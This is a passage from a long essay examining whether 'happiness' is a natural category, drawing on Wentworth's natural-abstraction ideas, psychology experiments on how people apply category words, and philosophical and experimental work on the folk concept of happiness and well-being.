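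If what we learn about each kind of happiness also holds for the other, a single pattern probably lies behind the word. If the two kinds have different causes and last for different lengths of time, "happiness" is closer to "bat", which names two unrelated things. Even if the findings clearly hold for both kinds, that would not show that happy people form a cluster, because two scores can also predict each other well when people vary smoothly along a range.

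Wentworth mentions a rougher sign on AXRP. He says that people keep getting confused when they use a word with no natural pattern behind it, because nobody has quite the same concept. That may be true of some words, but confusion would not help us spot "bat", which names two patterns and confuses hardly anyone.

### Choosing the features first

Another commenter on *Classification of AI alignment research* agreed that a category can be well defined without settling every case, but denied that anyone could define one perfectly. Before we can find a cluster, we have to decide what counts as one thing, which properties to measure and how to measure them. Each decision simplifies the world a little, and a bell curve simplifies it further.

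Wentworth replied that the concept refers to the pattern in the world, not to anyone's model of it. A person's rough model of trees could not predict much unless it matched something real, and the real thing need not follow a bell curve. This reply addresses the bell curve better than the features, because successful prediction shows that a pattern exists but does not rule out others that a different choice of features would have revealed.

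Dolphins are the standard example. They group with fish by shape, fins and habitat, and with mammals by ancestry, warm blood and milk. Neither grouping is a mistake, and both support new predictions. On AXRP, Wentworth places whales at least on the edge of both clusters, which he doesn't think naturally exclude each other. He says fish are still the better guide to the shape of a whale's body, but biologists mostly want to know about metabolism and genes, for which mammals are the better guide. Similarly, "tree" groups plants by how they grow rather than by ancestry, since an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine.

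The result of the prediction test therefore depends on what we want to predict. We can learn about a whale's shape from trout and about its milk from cows. Pleasant feelings and favourable judgements of life could likewise predict each other well on some subjects and badly on others. We would then have to decide which subjects matter before we could say whether happiness is one thing.

Wentworth expects the patterns available to a mind to be few and well separated, with no rival concept that is almost the same as "tree". He accepts that what a mind cares about affects which patterns it uses, so an alien with no interest in the surface of the Earth would probably have no concept of trees. If a plot has six clumps of points in two rows and three columns, one method may find six groups, another the two rows and another the three columns, but we wouldn't expect a continuous series of answers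 in between. This seems right when there are clumps, but without them, as with bathwater temperature, the dividing line can go anywhere. Even with a short list of candidates, we would still have to choose between them, and the list for happiness could include feeling, judgement and the two combined.

Wentworth's later idea of a "natural latent" makes part of this exact. A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe, as the typical features of oaks explain why one oak wood resembles another. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

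- Once we know it, neither wood tells us anything more about the other.
- We can work it out from either wood alone.

Suppose Anna and Ben each have a summary of oaks that meets both conditions. We can work out Ben's summary from either wood, and the two answers always agree. Once we know Anna's summary, the woods are independent of each other, so the two answers are too. Independent answers can always agree only if each has just one possible value. Anna's summary therefore determines Ben's, and by the same reasoning Ben's determines Anna's.

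This would explain how different minds could arrive at the same concept. However, it assumes that they observe the same things, so it leaves open which features to use. It also doesn't require clusters. The temperature of a bath meets both conditions for the readings of two accurate thermometers, even though bath temperatures vary continuously. Happiness could likewise be a real quantity that different learners would all discover, even if happy people didn't form a separate group.

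### When a decision turns on the edge

Suppose a government pays landowners for every tree on their land, and one landowner fills a field with trays of seedlings. Knowing exactly what the average tree is like won't tell an official how much to pay. Critics have raised the same difficulty about relying on natural concepts to make AI systems safe. A system could learn a concept's typical cases well, but the harm it does might depend on how it treats cases at the edge. Two systems that learned from slightly different examples would agree about oaks but could disagree about seedlings. Edge cases may also be the hardest to learn from data or to test.

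Adding features makes the problem worse when they support different classifications, as a dolphin's do. But extra measurements can also separate groups, so the problem doesn't have to get worse as the number of features grows, although one critic suspected it would.

Wentworth answers that the concept is the cluster itself, summarised by figures such as its centre and spread. On this view, definitions try to cut up clusters with something like flat planes, which handle edge cases badly. That may well be right about what words mean, but the official still has to decide whether to pay in a borderline case.

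The official could often do without the word "tree". If the government is paying for stored carbon, the official can ask how much carbon the seedlings store instead of whether they are trees. This is harder with happiness, because people often want it for its own sake. Someone may have to choose between a job that would make her days pleasant and one she would look back on with pride. If all she wants is to be happy, she can't decide by asking what happiness is for. Her choice depends on the part of the concept that typical cases leave open, since in those cases she would have both the pleasant days and the pride.

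### The things people value and "human values"

A natural abstraction is a summary of the world that many different learners would arrive at because it captures a real pattern. In AXRP, Wentworth hypothesizes that many kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same summaries, that these are mostly the ones humans already use, and that they mostly consist of information that still matters far away from the thing itself. For example, the exact position of a molecule inside a tree makes no predictable difference to a distant observer, because the jostling of the air drowns out its effect, but the tree's species may still matter a great deal.

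Wentworth applied this idea to values in his 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*. He thought "human" was a natural abstraction in the same way as "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn to predict the world would develop a simple internal representation of human values. The comparison with branches seems strained, because people disagree about whether someone's values are what she wants now or what she would approve of after thinking it over, while two people measuring a tree's branches know they are measuring the same thing.

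He later distinguished two claims and said the essay had explained the difference badly. He endorses the first, that the things humans value are natural abstractions, but says he is agnostic about the second, that "human values" is itself a natural abstraction. He thinks, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation are more likely candidates, and he allows that they may be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds. This is weaker than his position in the argument about trees, where he compared "human values" directly to "flower".

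A concept can be natural in more than one way. Almost any intelligent being would probably form the concept of a sphere. Few would form the concept of the human body's shape without having met humans, but any that dealt with us would need it. If "human values" is natural only in this second way, a machine that lives among people could still learn the concept. But there might be several equally good accounts of what a given person values, and more ways of combining those accounts across people.

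In the argument about trees, Wentworth considered the worry that a person's idea of her own values might fit several patterns equally well. He replied that people revise that idea as they learn more, and that the real target is whatever their revisions lead towards. This works only if the revisions lead to one place. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* says that there is no single point to which all human values would move on reflection. This doesn't refute Wentworth, because he had deliberately set aside differences between people. But one person might also come to prize cheerful days or a life well spent depending on which experiences she had first, and then her revisions would not lead to a single target either.

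Happiness seems to fall under the claim that Wentworth endorses, because people value it. His usual examples are things like trees, which exist whether or not anyone values them. If being happy only means feeling good, happiness also exists whether or not anyone values it, and a learner who cared nothing for people could find the pattern by observing them. If it also means that one's life is going well, the learner would need to know what makes a life go well. Whether happiness is a natural abstraction would then depend partly on whether human values are, and Wentworth is agnostic about that.

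## Experiments on how people apply category words

Psychologists have asked large groups of people questions like the one Wentworth and his critic disagreed about, whether a log is a tree. Some of their experiments can show whether people who disagree are using different criteria or the same criteria with different cutoffs.

### Typical members and borderline cases

In *Family resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) made Wittgenstein's idea measurable. They ran six experiments to test whether the most typical members of a category have the most in common with the other members. For two of these experiments, they already had typicality ratings for each member, and they asked people to list its attributes. One way to score such lists is to give each attribute a point for every member that has it, then add up the points for each member's attributes. Among robins, sparrows, eagles and penguins,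 having feathers is worth 4 points and flying is worth 3, so a robin gets 7 points from the two and a penguin gets 4. Members whose attributes were more widespread in the category tended to be rated more typical, and the correlations were strong.

Rosch and Mervis predicted that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with other categories. They expected these two tendencies to coincide because categories tend to follow the way attributes go together in the world. They made this claim only about concrete objects, so it doesn't cover happiness.

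Their result is consistent with a cluster that has a centre, but other arrangements would produce it too. If warm baths are spread evenly over a range of 10 degrees, a bath in the middle differs from the others by 2.5 degrees on average, and a bath at either end differs by 5. The middle bath is therefore the most like the rest, even though the baths don't form a cluster.

In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 Princeton students whether items belonged to categories, such as whether an apple is a fruit. The students judged 540 pairs, then judged them all again in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were of their categories. The first group agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and gave the same answers both times. They disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed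 their own answers between sessions. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that they changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

Hampton reanalysed these data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that typicality predicted most of the answers. The more typical an item was, the more likely people were to accept it, as we would expect if they accept whatever is similar enough to the centre of the category. There were systematic exceptions, partly because people gave unfamiliar items misleading typicality ratings. Hampton has also described such categories as single clusters, in which people agree about the centre and the vagueness and disagreement are at the boundary.

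### Why a changed answer is hard to interpret

Suppose a student says in the first session that bookends are furniture and denies it in the second. She may have a single criterion, such as how much a thing helps to furnish a room, and have applied it more strictly the second time, which would be a case of vagueness. Or she may have two criteria, usefulness in a room and being large enough to stand on the floor, and have thought of a different one each time, which would be closer to ambiguity. Repeating the question would show how often her answer changes, but not which explanation is correct.

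Disagreement between two students is just as hard to interpret, so we have to compare their answers about several items. If people judge sports only by how strenuous they are, and differ only in how strenuous they think a sport must be, nobody should accept darts and reject hiking, which is more strenuous. Someone who cares more about rules and competition might do so. One person's answers could be a mistake, but if many people give the same answers, they are probably using another criterion.

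### Separating strictness from criteria

Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, built this reasoning into a statistical model. They asked 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven to mark 24 items for each of eight categories as members or non-members.

In the model, each item has a position b on a scale, and each student has a cut-off t on the same scale. The probability that the student accepts the item is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(b − t))), where a controls how sharply the answers change near the cut-off. This probability is 50% for an item exactly at the cut-off and rises as the item moves above it. Because the model is a mixture, it can also divide the students into groups, each with its own positions for the items. The researchers infer from the answers which students belong to which group.

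For sports, the best version of the model had two groups. Hiking was at −1.25 and darts at 0.38 in the first group, while hiking was at 0.45 and darts at −0.95 in the second. If a is 1 and the cut-off is 0, a student in the first group would accept hiking 22% of the time and darts 59%, while a student in the second would accept hiking 61% of the time and darts 28%. A stricter student would be less likely to accept either activity, but changing the cut-off cannot change which of the two a student is more likely to accept.

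Verheyen and Storms chose the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion, where a lower score is better. For fruits, each added group raised the score by about 150 points, roughly the penalty for the extra estimates alone. For sports, moving from one group to two lowered the score by 241 points.

| Category | Groups of students | Share of students in each group | Correlation between groups' item positions |
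|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | – |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

When people argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable, they may well share a criterion and differ only in how strictly they apply it. For fish, though, most students thought whales were more likely than oysters to count as fish, while a smaller group thought the opposite. The groups' judgments were still highly correlated, so they agreed about most items, which helps explain how they can talk about sport without noticing the difference.

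To identify the criteria, Verheyen and Storms collected attributes that students considered important for each category and asked five students to judge which items had each attribute. Both groups gave weight to physical effort when judging sports. The group that favoured darts also gave weight to having rules, being played indoors and being performed individually. The two groups' criteria therefore overlapped, unlike the criteria for the two kinds of bat.

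Verheyen and Storms count any difference in criteria as ambiguity, which is broader than saying that a word has more than one sense. They deny that their groups use unrelated senses, and compare the difference to seeing the same category from different points of view. They accept that the weight students give to rules may vary continuously, from none to a great deal, and that the model may have imposed separate groups on this range. The students answered only once, so we don't know whether someone in the hiking group would have favoured darts a month later. A student who switched might know both criteria and choose between them, as English speakers choose between the senses of "bat".

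### Counting the variants of a concept

Celeste Kidd's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to count how many versions of a concept people have. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and asked half about animals and half about American politicians. Each person in the animal group was given one target, such as a finch, and all 36 pairs of the nine other animals. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Every pair came up twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time, so they weren't answering at random.

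The researchers then grouped people who gave similar answers. They used a Dirichlet process mixture, which Miller and Harrison showed can report too many groups. The model starts from a rule called the Chinese restaurant process, under which a new person either joins an existing group, with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. If the first ten people form groups of six and four, the eleventh has a 6 in 11 chance of joining the larger group, a 4 in 11 chance of joining the smaller and a 1 in 11 chance of starting a third. The model combines these starting probabilities with the answers, assuming that people in a group have the same probability of giving each answer. Marti and colleagues set the allowance for noise to match the 88% rate at which people gave the same answer when asked a question again.

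Marti and colleagues tested up to 100 people per word and found 5 to 13 groups of people for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two people chosen at random belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. The researchers then estimated how many groups exist in the whole population, using a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Suppose 90 people form ten groups, four of which contain one person and two of which contain two. The basic formula adds about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups, for a total of 14. The estimates ranged from about 5 to about 50, depending on the word, and the researchers summarise their results as at least ten to thirty variants for even common nouns.

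A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. Sixteen people suggested adjectives, and 1,000 others said whether each adjective applied to two animals or two politicians. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of that disagreement could be about what "graceful" means.

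The number of groups found may partly reflect the model's starting assumptions. Under the Chinese restaurant process, we would expect about five groups among 90 people before any answers are included, and five is also the lowest number found for any animal in the first experiment. Marti and colleagues got similar results when they instead treated every possible grouping as equally probable beforehand, so the answers must have a considerable effect on the count. But that alternative favours even more groups, so it doesn't show what would happen if we expected only one or two.

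The model also does not allow for gradual differences between people in the same group. Verheyen and Storms let members of a group differ in strictness, but this model can represent a continuous range of opinion only as several groups. The formula for unseen groups also depends heavily on the number of groups with a single member, and this kind of model tends to create too many of them. In the example above, six such groups instead of four would raise the estimated number of unseen groups from 4 to 9.

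Marti and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low, because they asked only a few questions and people's answers were not perfectly reliable. More questions could reveal further differences. Their evidence that people vary in stable ways is convincing, but the number of variants they estimate seems to depend too much on the method to treat as a fact about the population.

It is also unclear how much of this variation is in the meanings of words. Two people may disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still call the same birds finches, and neither experiment asked people to pick out finches.

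The finding about agreement is more secure because it doesn't depend on the clustering. People typically guessed that about two thirds of others would give the same answer as they did, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses did rise when agreement was very high, and the rank correlation between guessed and actual agreement was 0.45. But someone who writes a survey question about happiness, or labels examples of it for an AI system, can't safely rely on a feeling that everyone understands the word the same way.

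### Groupings that people find obvious

In all the experiments above, people already knew the categories. *Measuring category intuitiveness in unconstrained categorization tasks* (Pothos, Perlman and colleagues, 2011) tested which groupings people make when they are given no category words. 169 students at Swansea University received nine sets of 16 cards showing spider-like figures that differed in body and leg length. They could sort each set into as many groups as seemed natural. There are about 10 billion ways to divide 16 cards, so if many students divided a set in exactly the same way, something about the figures must have suggested that division.

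When the figures formed five small, tight clusters, 60 students produced the same grouping. With three clusters, 55 students agreed, and with two, 32 did. For a set with no planned structure, the most common grouping occurred only three times. Another set had two clusters that were spread out but completely separate. Surprisingly, only eight students agreed on a grouping for it, although a simple line would have divided the figures correctly.

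The tightness of the clusters predicted agreement much better than their number or the distance between them. With only nine sets, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that agreement is better evidence for clusters than disagreement is against them. If people can't agree on how to divide happy people into kinds, there may be no kinds, or there may be two kinds whose members vary widely.

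Pothos and colleagues also told the students which two features mattered and that both were equally important. Anyone sorting people by happiness would first have to decide which features matter and how much weight to give each.

### Whether people sense which concepts generalise

In *Concept Appraisal*, Thorne, Quilty-Dunn and colleagues (2021) asked whether people have a sense of which concepts let them apply what they learn about some members to others. In the first of five studies, 399 people rated 160 concepts from four areas: kinds of people, pastimes, health, and plants and animals. Each person used one of eight scales. On one scale, people rated how likely it was that a new property found in some members of a category would apply to others. The instructions gave sharks as an example of a category that supports such generalisations and weeds as an example of one that doesn't.

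The ratings on every scale had a reliability above 0.86, out of a maximum of 1, so the average rating of each concept was stable. But each average combined the ratings of about 50 people, and with that many raters, a reliability of 0.86 requires a correlation of only about 0.11 between any two of them. People therefore share a sense of which concepts generalise, though individuals may differ widely.

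The ratings also predicted how other people reasoned. In the fourth study, participants learned that three library users had a certain personality type and judged how likely the next library user was to have it. They generalised more readily when the first group had rated the concept as good for generalising (a correlation of about 0.49). Ratings of how well people understood a concept made almost no difference to these judgements. In the fifth study, participants predicted the personality of someone who belonged to two categories with opposite tendencies, such as a police officer who used a library. When the categories differed in their ratings for generalisation and related qualities, people relied on the higher-rated one 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

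Thorne and colleagues didn't test whether these judgements were correct. A shared stereotype may lead people to agree that police officers have similar personalities. People's confidence in a concept therefore doesn't show that facts about logs hold for saplings, which has to be checked separately.

The method could still show whether people think of happiness as one kind of thing. Researchers could tell participants that three cheerful people have some unfamiliar property, then ask how likely it is that a person who is satisfied with their life but rarely cheerful has it too. If participants think this is likely, they are treating cheerfulness and life satisfaction as closely related.

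### Using these designs on happiness

Most of these experiments concern things we can point to. People can look at a chair before deciding whether it is furniture, but they usually judge another person's happiness from behaviour or from what that person says. "Sciences" is the most abstract category that Verheyen and Storms tested, and the only one that needed three groups. This might mean that abstract words vary more, but one category is too few to tell. Marti and colleagues cite a study more closely related to happiness, in which Bush (1973) found that individuals differ in how they perceive adjectives for feelings.

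Verheyen and Storms's design would be the easiest to adapt to "happiness". The items could be short descriptions of people instead of activities, as in some experiments on the word "happy". One might describe a cheerful man with a low opinion of his life, and another a woman who is proud of her life but often gloomy. If people differed only in how strictly they applied the word, they would all put the descriptions in roughly the same order. If some put the cheerful man first and others the proud woman, and each group did the same with similar descriptions, they would probably be using different criteria.

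Researchers would need to repeat the questions a few weeks later. If the same people favoured the cheerful man both times, they would seem to have a settled criterion. If many people changed their answers to all the similar descriptions together, they would probably know both criteria and choose between them. If their answers changed only for descriptions near their cut-offs, vagueness would be the simpler explanation.

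The choice of descriptions could determine the result. Verheyen and Storms could detect two criteria for sports because their list included activities such as hiking and darts, which meet one criterion but not the other. If every cheerful person on a list were also satisfied with their life, the word would seem to have a single criterion, however differently people understood it. A list of only cases that meet one criterion but not the other would make the differences look larger than they are in everyday conversation.

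## Philosophical accounts of happiness and tests of ordinary usage

Someone who says Genghis Khan was happy might mean he was usually in good spirits, or that his life went well for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) treats these as two senses of the word, each with its own philosophical literature. In the psychological sense, happiness is a state of mind, as depression is, and we can call people happy without envying them. In the other sense, happiness is roughly well-being, and calling someone happy is a value judgement. Two historians who agreed about everything Genghis Khan did and felt could still disagree about his well-being. One might think people do well when they get what they want, while the other might think a cruel life is a poor one even if it succeeds.

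Grammar is some guide to what "happy" means. "She is happy" usually describes a state of mind, while "she had a happy life" is closer to well-being, since lives don't have moods. The philosopher Dan Haybron found much the same difference in informal surveys, which he summarised in *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*. He also told people about a man who believed his life was going well when it was going catastrophically badly. According to *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), they thought the man was happy but lacked well-being. People evidently distinguish the two, but here they had a different word for each, so the result doesn't show that "happy" has both senses.

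### Three accounts of a state of mind

Philosophers who take happiness to be a state of mind disagree about which one. Hedonists identify it with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Their best argument is that the pleasantness of our experience matters to us, and some philosophers have thought that nothing else does. But a deeply distressed woman might keep herself so busy that most of her waking hours are pleasant, and break down in tears only in the odd quiet moment. A hedonist may have to call her happy, because the tears take up so little of her time. Hedonists also have to count the pleasure of eating a cracker toward happiness, though it hardly seems to affect how happy anyone is.

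On the life satisfaction account, being happy means having a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole. Its main attraction is that it reflects people's own priorities. An artist who cares far more about her work than her comfort may suffer a great deal and still wholeheartedly approve of her life, so on this account she can be called happy in her own way. The account also allows the order of good and bad periods to matter. Many people would prefer a life that ends well to one that peaks in the middle, even if the pleasant moments add up to the same total.

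The suffering artist is also the usual objection to equating happiness with life satisfaction, because many people wouldn't call someone in constant misery happy. A subtler difficulty is that being satisfied requires a standard for a good enough life, and our values may not determine one. A person might reasonably be satisfied with a life she rates at 2 out of 10, or insist on a 9. She might feel satisfied after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, although nothing else in her life has changed. A cancer patient might become more satisfied after his diagnosis because he is newly grateful for what he has, even though he believes he is worse off. If happiness is life satisfaction, he has become happier, and we can no longer treat an increase in happiness as a good sign that someone's life is going better.

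Haybron defends a third account, on which happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of being depressed or anxious. It covers moods and emotions, and in his version the tendency to fall into them, but not pleasures that don't affect a person's emotions. The best argument for it is that an emotional condition affects how people behave and respond to events more deeply than a series of pleasures does. The account also explains why the distressed woman isn't happy. It handles the artist less well if her despair comes with work she would choose again, because it has to count her as unhappy however well her life is going by her own standards.

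We could combine the accounts instead of choosing one, as psychologists often do when they define happiness as frequent pleasant feelings, few unpleasant ones and high life satisfaction. This covers most everyday uses of the word. But the parts may matter for quite different reasons, and then learning that someone is happy would tell us little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls happiness a "mongrel concept", a phrase Ned Block applied to consciousness, because people use the word for different things in different contexts. It suggests asking why we care about happiness and which state of mind best fits that concern.

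### Banning the word

If people use the word for different things, the three accounts may not be rivals. David Chalmers proposed a way to find out in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). He begins with a puzzle from William James, in which a squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree. The squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Two people who agree about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment can disagree only about what "going round" means.

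Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and look for a sentence, in the remaining vocabulary, that the two sides still disagree about. The sentence has to be part of the original dispute, and the disagreement over it can't be merely verbal. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was normally just about the word. Otherwise the disagreement was real, and the two sides can now state it more clearly.

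Suppose Ruth is contented and approves of her life whenever she thinks about it, but feels little joy. Dan enjoys most of his days but judges his life a failure. A life satisfaction theorist would call Ruth happy and Dan unhappy, while a hedonist would call Dan happy and Ruth barely so. If neither theorist could use the word "happy", they would agree that Dan's days are pleasant and that he thinks badly of his life. They would also agree about Ruth, and would expect the same things of both people in future. So far, they differ only over the word, like the two people arguing about the squirrel.

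The ban also has to cover near-synonyms such as "contented", which could mean that Ruth feels calm or only that she has no complaints about her life. An emotional state theorist would count calm towards her happiness, but not a flat mood with no complaints. Once we say which she has, that part of the dispute disappears.

The theorists may still disagree about other things. Suppose Dan's friends could persuade him that his life is a success, but only by making him more serious and less cheerful. The theorists might disagree about whether that would be good for him. They might also disagree about whether moods or judgements explain more of what people do, which psychologists can investigate, and about what most English speakers mean by "happy", which is a question about a word but still has a factual answer.

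Disputes about well-being are harder to dissolve. If we ban "well-being", the two sides can argue instead about what is good for Dan, or what someone who cared about him should want for his sake. If we ban those phrases too, they may have no words left to state their disagreement, although they still seem to disagree. Chalmers thinks this can happen when a concept is too basic to explain in other terms, and he suggests "ought" as a possible example. The three psychological accounts therefore seem largely to describe different things, while theories of well-being seem to be real rivals. The things the psychological accounts describe may still be closely connected, since learning about people's moods might help us predict how they judge their lives.

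### Whether a bad person can be happy

All three accounts assume that we can tell whether people are happy from their state of mind alone. Experiments by Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and others suggest that ordinary speakers may not agree. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues told participants about Sarah, a nurse at a children's hospital who feels good almost every day, rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with the way she lives. In one version she gives sick children vitamins that taste like sweets, and in the other she poisons them. Participants rated their agreement with "Sarah is happy" from 1 to 7. Other participants read about a school janitor or an uncle. The researchers excluded anyone who denied that the character had the feelings and satisfaction described.

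The good characters received an average rating of 6.34 and the bad ones 5.44. Another 184 people read both versions of a story, so they could see that only the morality differed, and they gave average ratings of 6.48 and 5.63. The researchers found no sign that experts on happiness differed from people with no training.

To test whether participants just doubted that a bad person could feel so good, Phillips and colleagues asked some people whether the character "feels good" instead of "is happy". The character's morality made almost no difference to ratings of feeling good, which averaged 6.60 for good characters and 6.57 for bad ones, but it did affect ratings of happiness, which averaged 6.59 and 5.87.

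Another study, with 400 participants, compared moral differences between characters with differences in their wealth, work or surroundings. Only some participants learned that the characters felt good and were satisfied with their lives.

| What differed between the lives | Told about feelings and satisfaction? | Good life | Bad life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | No | 4.65 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
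| Morality | Yes | 6.29 | 4.93 | 1.36 |
| Wealth, work or surroundings | No | 5.76 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Wealth, work or surroundings | Yes | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.29 |

Once participants knew how the characters felt, poverty or a terrible job hardly affected their judgments of the characters' happiness. They had apparently treated these circumstances only as signs of how somebody was likely to feel. The same information removed less than half of the effect of morality, so Phillips and colleagues conclude that morality is one of the criteria for happiness. In another of their studies, however, a violent white supremacist received a higher average happiness rating (5.74) than a shallow liar who used other people (5.23), so greater wickedness doesn't always mean less happiness. The researchers suggest that the relevant value might be having a meaningful life.

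An earlier paper, *The Good in Happiness* (2014), found that "unhappy" works differently from "happy". Phillips, Nyholm and Liao told 115 people about Mark, who is distressed and dissatisfied. In one version he volunteers in clinics in rural Africa, and in the other he travels from nightclub to nightclub. People rated the volunteer happier, at 2.68 against 1.63, but rated Mark about 5 for unhappiness in both versions. If they had thought the clubber felt worse, they should also have rated him unhappier. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao proposed that being happy means having good feelings that it isn't morally wrong to have, given the life one believes one is living.

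### A majority and a minority

In a draft paper, *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) reanalysed the ratings from people who had read both versions of a story. Two thirds had given the good and bad characters exactly the same rating. The average gap of 0.85 points therefore came entirely from the other third, who must have rated the bad character about two and a half points lower on average.

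About 80% of participants gave equal ratings for the two nurses, about 60% for the janitors and 50% for the uncles. The bad uncle rapes his niece, and the bad janitor steals from students to buy alcohol. In their written comments, some participants described the uncle as sick or deluded, and others assumed the janitor was an unhappy alcoholic. Kneer and Haybron think these participants were still using a psychological criterion but doubted that the character met it. They also argue that someone can feel good on most days and still be troubled underneath, which would explain why "feels good" and "is happy" received different ratings.

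To reduce such doubts, Kneer and Haybron wrote new stories about wrongdoing that was normal for its time and place. Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s, where his slaves live in harsh conditions, and Bernard is a doctor in the same region. Both are cheerful and untroubled, and sleep well. Other participants compared a ruthless warrior with a merciful trader. Of 164 people, about four in five rated the good and bad men equally happy, and the bad men's average happiness rating was nearly 6 out of 7. When asked directly what "happy" means, about the same share chose a definition based on a positive state of mind, with no moral requirement.

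These stories removed hints of distress and also made the wrongdoing socially acceptable. But about 80% had already rated the two nurses equally happy, and no society approves of poisoning children, so hidden distress is the likelier explanation for the lower figures in the other stories. Later research described by the Cognitive Science Society supports this explanation. Americans seem to think happiness requires inner harmony, and they will call a bad person happy if they believe the person is at peace.

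A minority do rate wrongdoers as less happy. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao had rejected the idea that "happy" has one moral and one purely psychological sense, partly because ratings of cheerful wrongdoers formed one hump instead of two. This is weak evidence, because two groups can overlap enough to form a single hump, as men's and women's heights do. If a third of participants gave ratings that averaged two and a half points below the rest, a standard deviation of 1.2 points within each group would probably merge the humps.

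Comparing each person's two ratings is more informative and suggests that people differ in whether they count morality at all. However, each participant compared only one pair of characters, so we don't know whether those who marked down the uncle would also have marked down Simon, as they should if they have a settled moral criterion.

### Happiness as luck

All of these studies were in English, and people elsewhere may mean something different by the words translated as "happiness". Oishi, Graham and colleagues compared dictionary definitions from 30 nations in *Concepts of Happiness Across Time and Cultures* (2013) and found that the most frequent was good luck and favourable external conditions. They also followed Webster's dictionaries from 1850 onwards and found that the definition in American English had shifted from this one to pleasant inner feelings. The older meaning survives in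 phrases like "a happy coincidence", and "happiness" comes from "hap", an old word for luck.

A dictionary that mentions luck may be describing a separate sense of the word. The Portuguese entry quoted in *Appendix A. Dictionary definitions of happiness across countries* gives satisfaction and contentment as one meaning of *felicidade*, good fortune as another and success as a third. A Portuguese speaker who calls a friend happy may therefore not mean that the friend is lucky. Dictionaries may also preserve meanings that people now seldom use.

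If luck were still central to what English speakers mean by "happy", external circumstances should have a large effect on whom they call happy. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that a person's state of mind mattered far more than circumstances for judgments of "happy", "doing well" and "good life". This makes Haybron's earlier survey about the deluded man harder to interpret, since people there had denied that a pleasant state of mind was enough for well-being. They may have reacted to how extreme his delusion was, or they may use "well-being" more strictly than "doing well".

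### Well-being as a network of causes

There are many accounts of happiness and no agreement about well-being, so we might suspect that there is no single subject to study. Michael Bishop and Anna Alexandrova, philosophers who work on the science of well-being, respond to this suspicion in opposite ways.

In *The Good Life* (2015), Bishop argues that well-being is a single thing whose parts belong together because they cause one another. Suppose a woman's cheerfulness wins her friends, her friends give her confidence, her confidence helps her at work, and her success keeps her cheerful. Bishop calls such a self-sustaining set of feelings, attitudes, traits and achievements a positive causal network. On his theory, people with stronger networks have more well-being, and fragments of a network also count. Hedonists focus on the woman's good mood and other theorists on her friendships or achievements,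 but all of them are describing parts of the same network.

The parts of such a network don't need to resemble one another, so it could unify well-being even if cheerfulness and professional success have nothing else in common. People who have one part should also tend to have the others. If the parts reinforced one another strongly enough, people might even separate into those in such a cycle and those outside it, with few in between. If the reinforcement were weak, the parts would be correlated but people wouldn't form clusters.

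Depression can sustain itself too, because people in a low mood often withdraw from their friends, and loneliness then lowers their mood further. So being self-sustaining can't be what makes a network good. Bishop needs a way to pick out positive states, and he counts, roughly, those that feel good or that the person or their culture values. Simon the plantation owner enjoys his life, is close to his family and lives among people who approve of him, so on Bishop's theory he probably has a great deal of well-being. Followers of Aristotle would disagree, because they think living well requires virtue. They could accept that Bishop has found a real pattern in people's lives and still deny that it is well-being.

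It is also unclear why the causal links should matter in themselves. A second woman might be just as cheerful and successful and have just as many friends, but owe each of these to a separate stroke of luck. Her good fortune is less likely to last, but she doesn't seem worse off today. Bishop's method is also open to question. He assumes at the outset that philosophers, psychologists and everyone else are mostly talking about the same thing, then looks for the theory that best fits what they say. Anyone who doubts that they are would reject his method.

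### Well-being that depends on context

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), Alexandrova defends contextualism, the view that "well-being" and "doing well" mean different things in different contexts. If a new mother slips on an icy pavement, the stranger who helps her up might say that she is doing well, meaning that she isn't hurt. Her social worker might use the same words to mean that she can meet her basic needs, and an old friend might mean that her life is going well overall. The stranger could be right even if the friend would be wrong to say the same thing.

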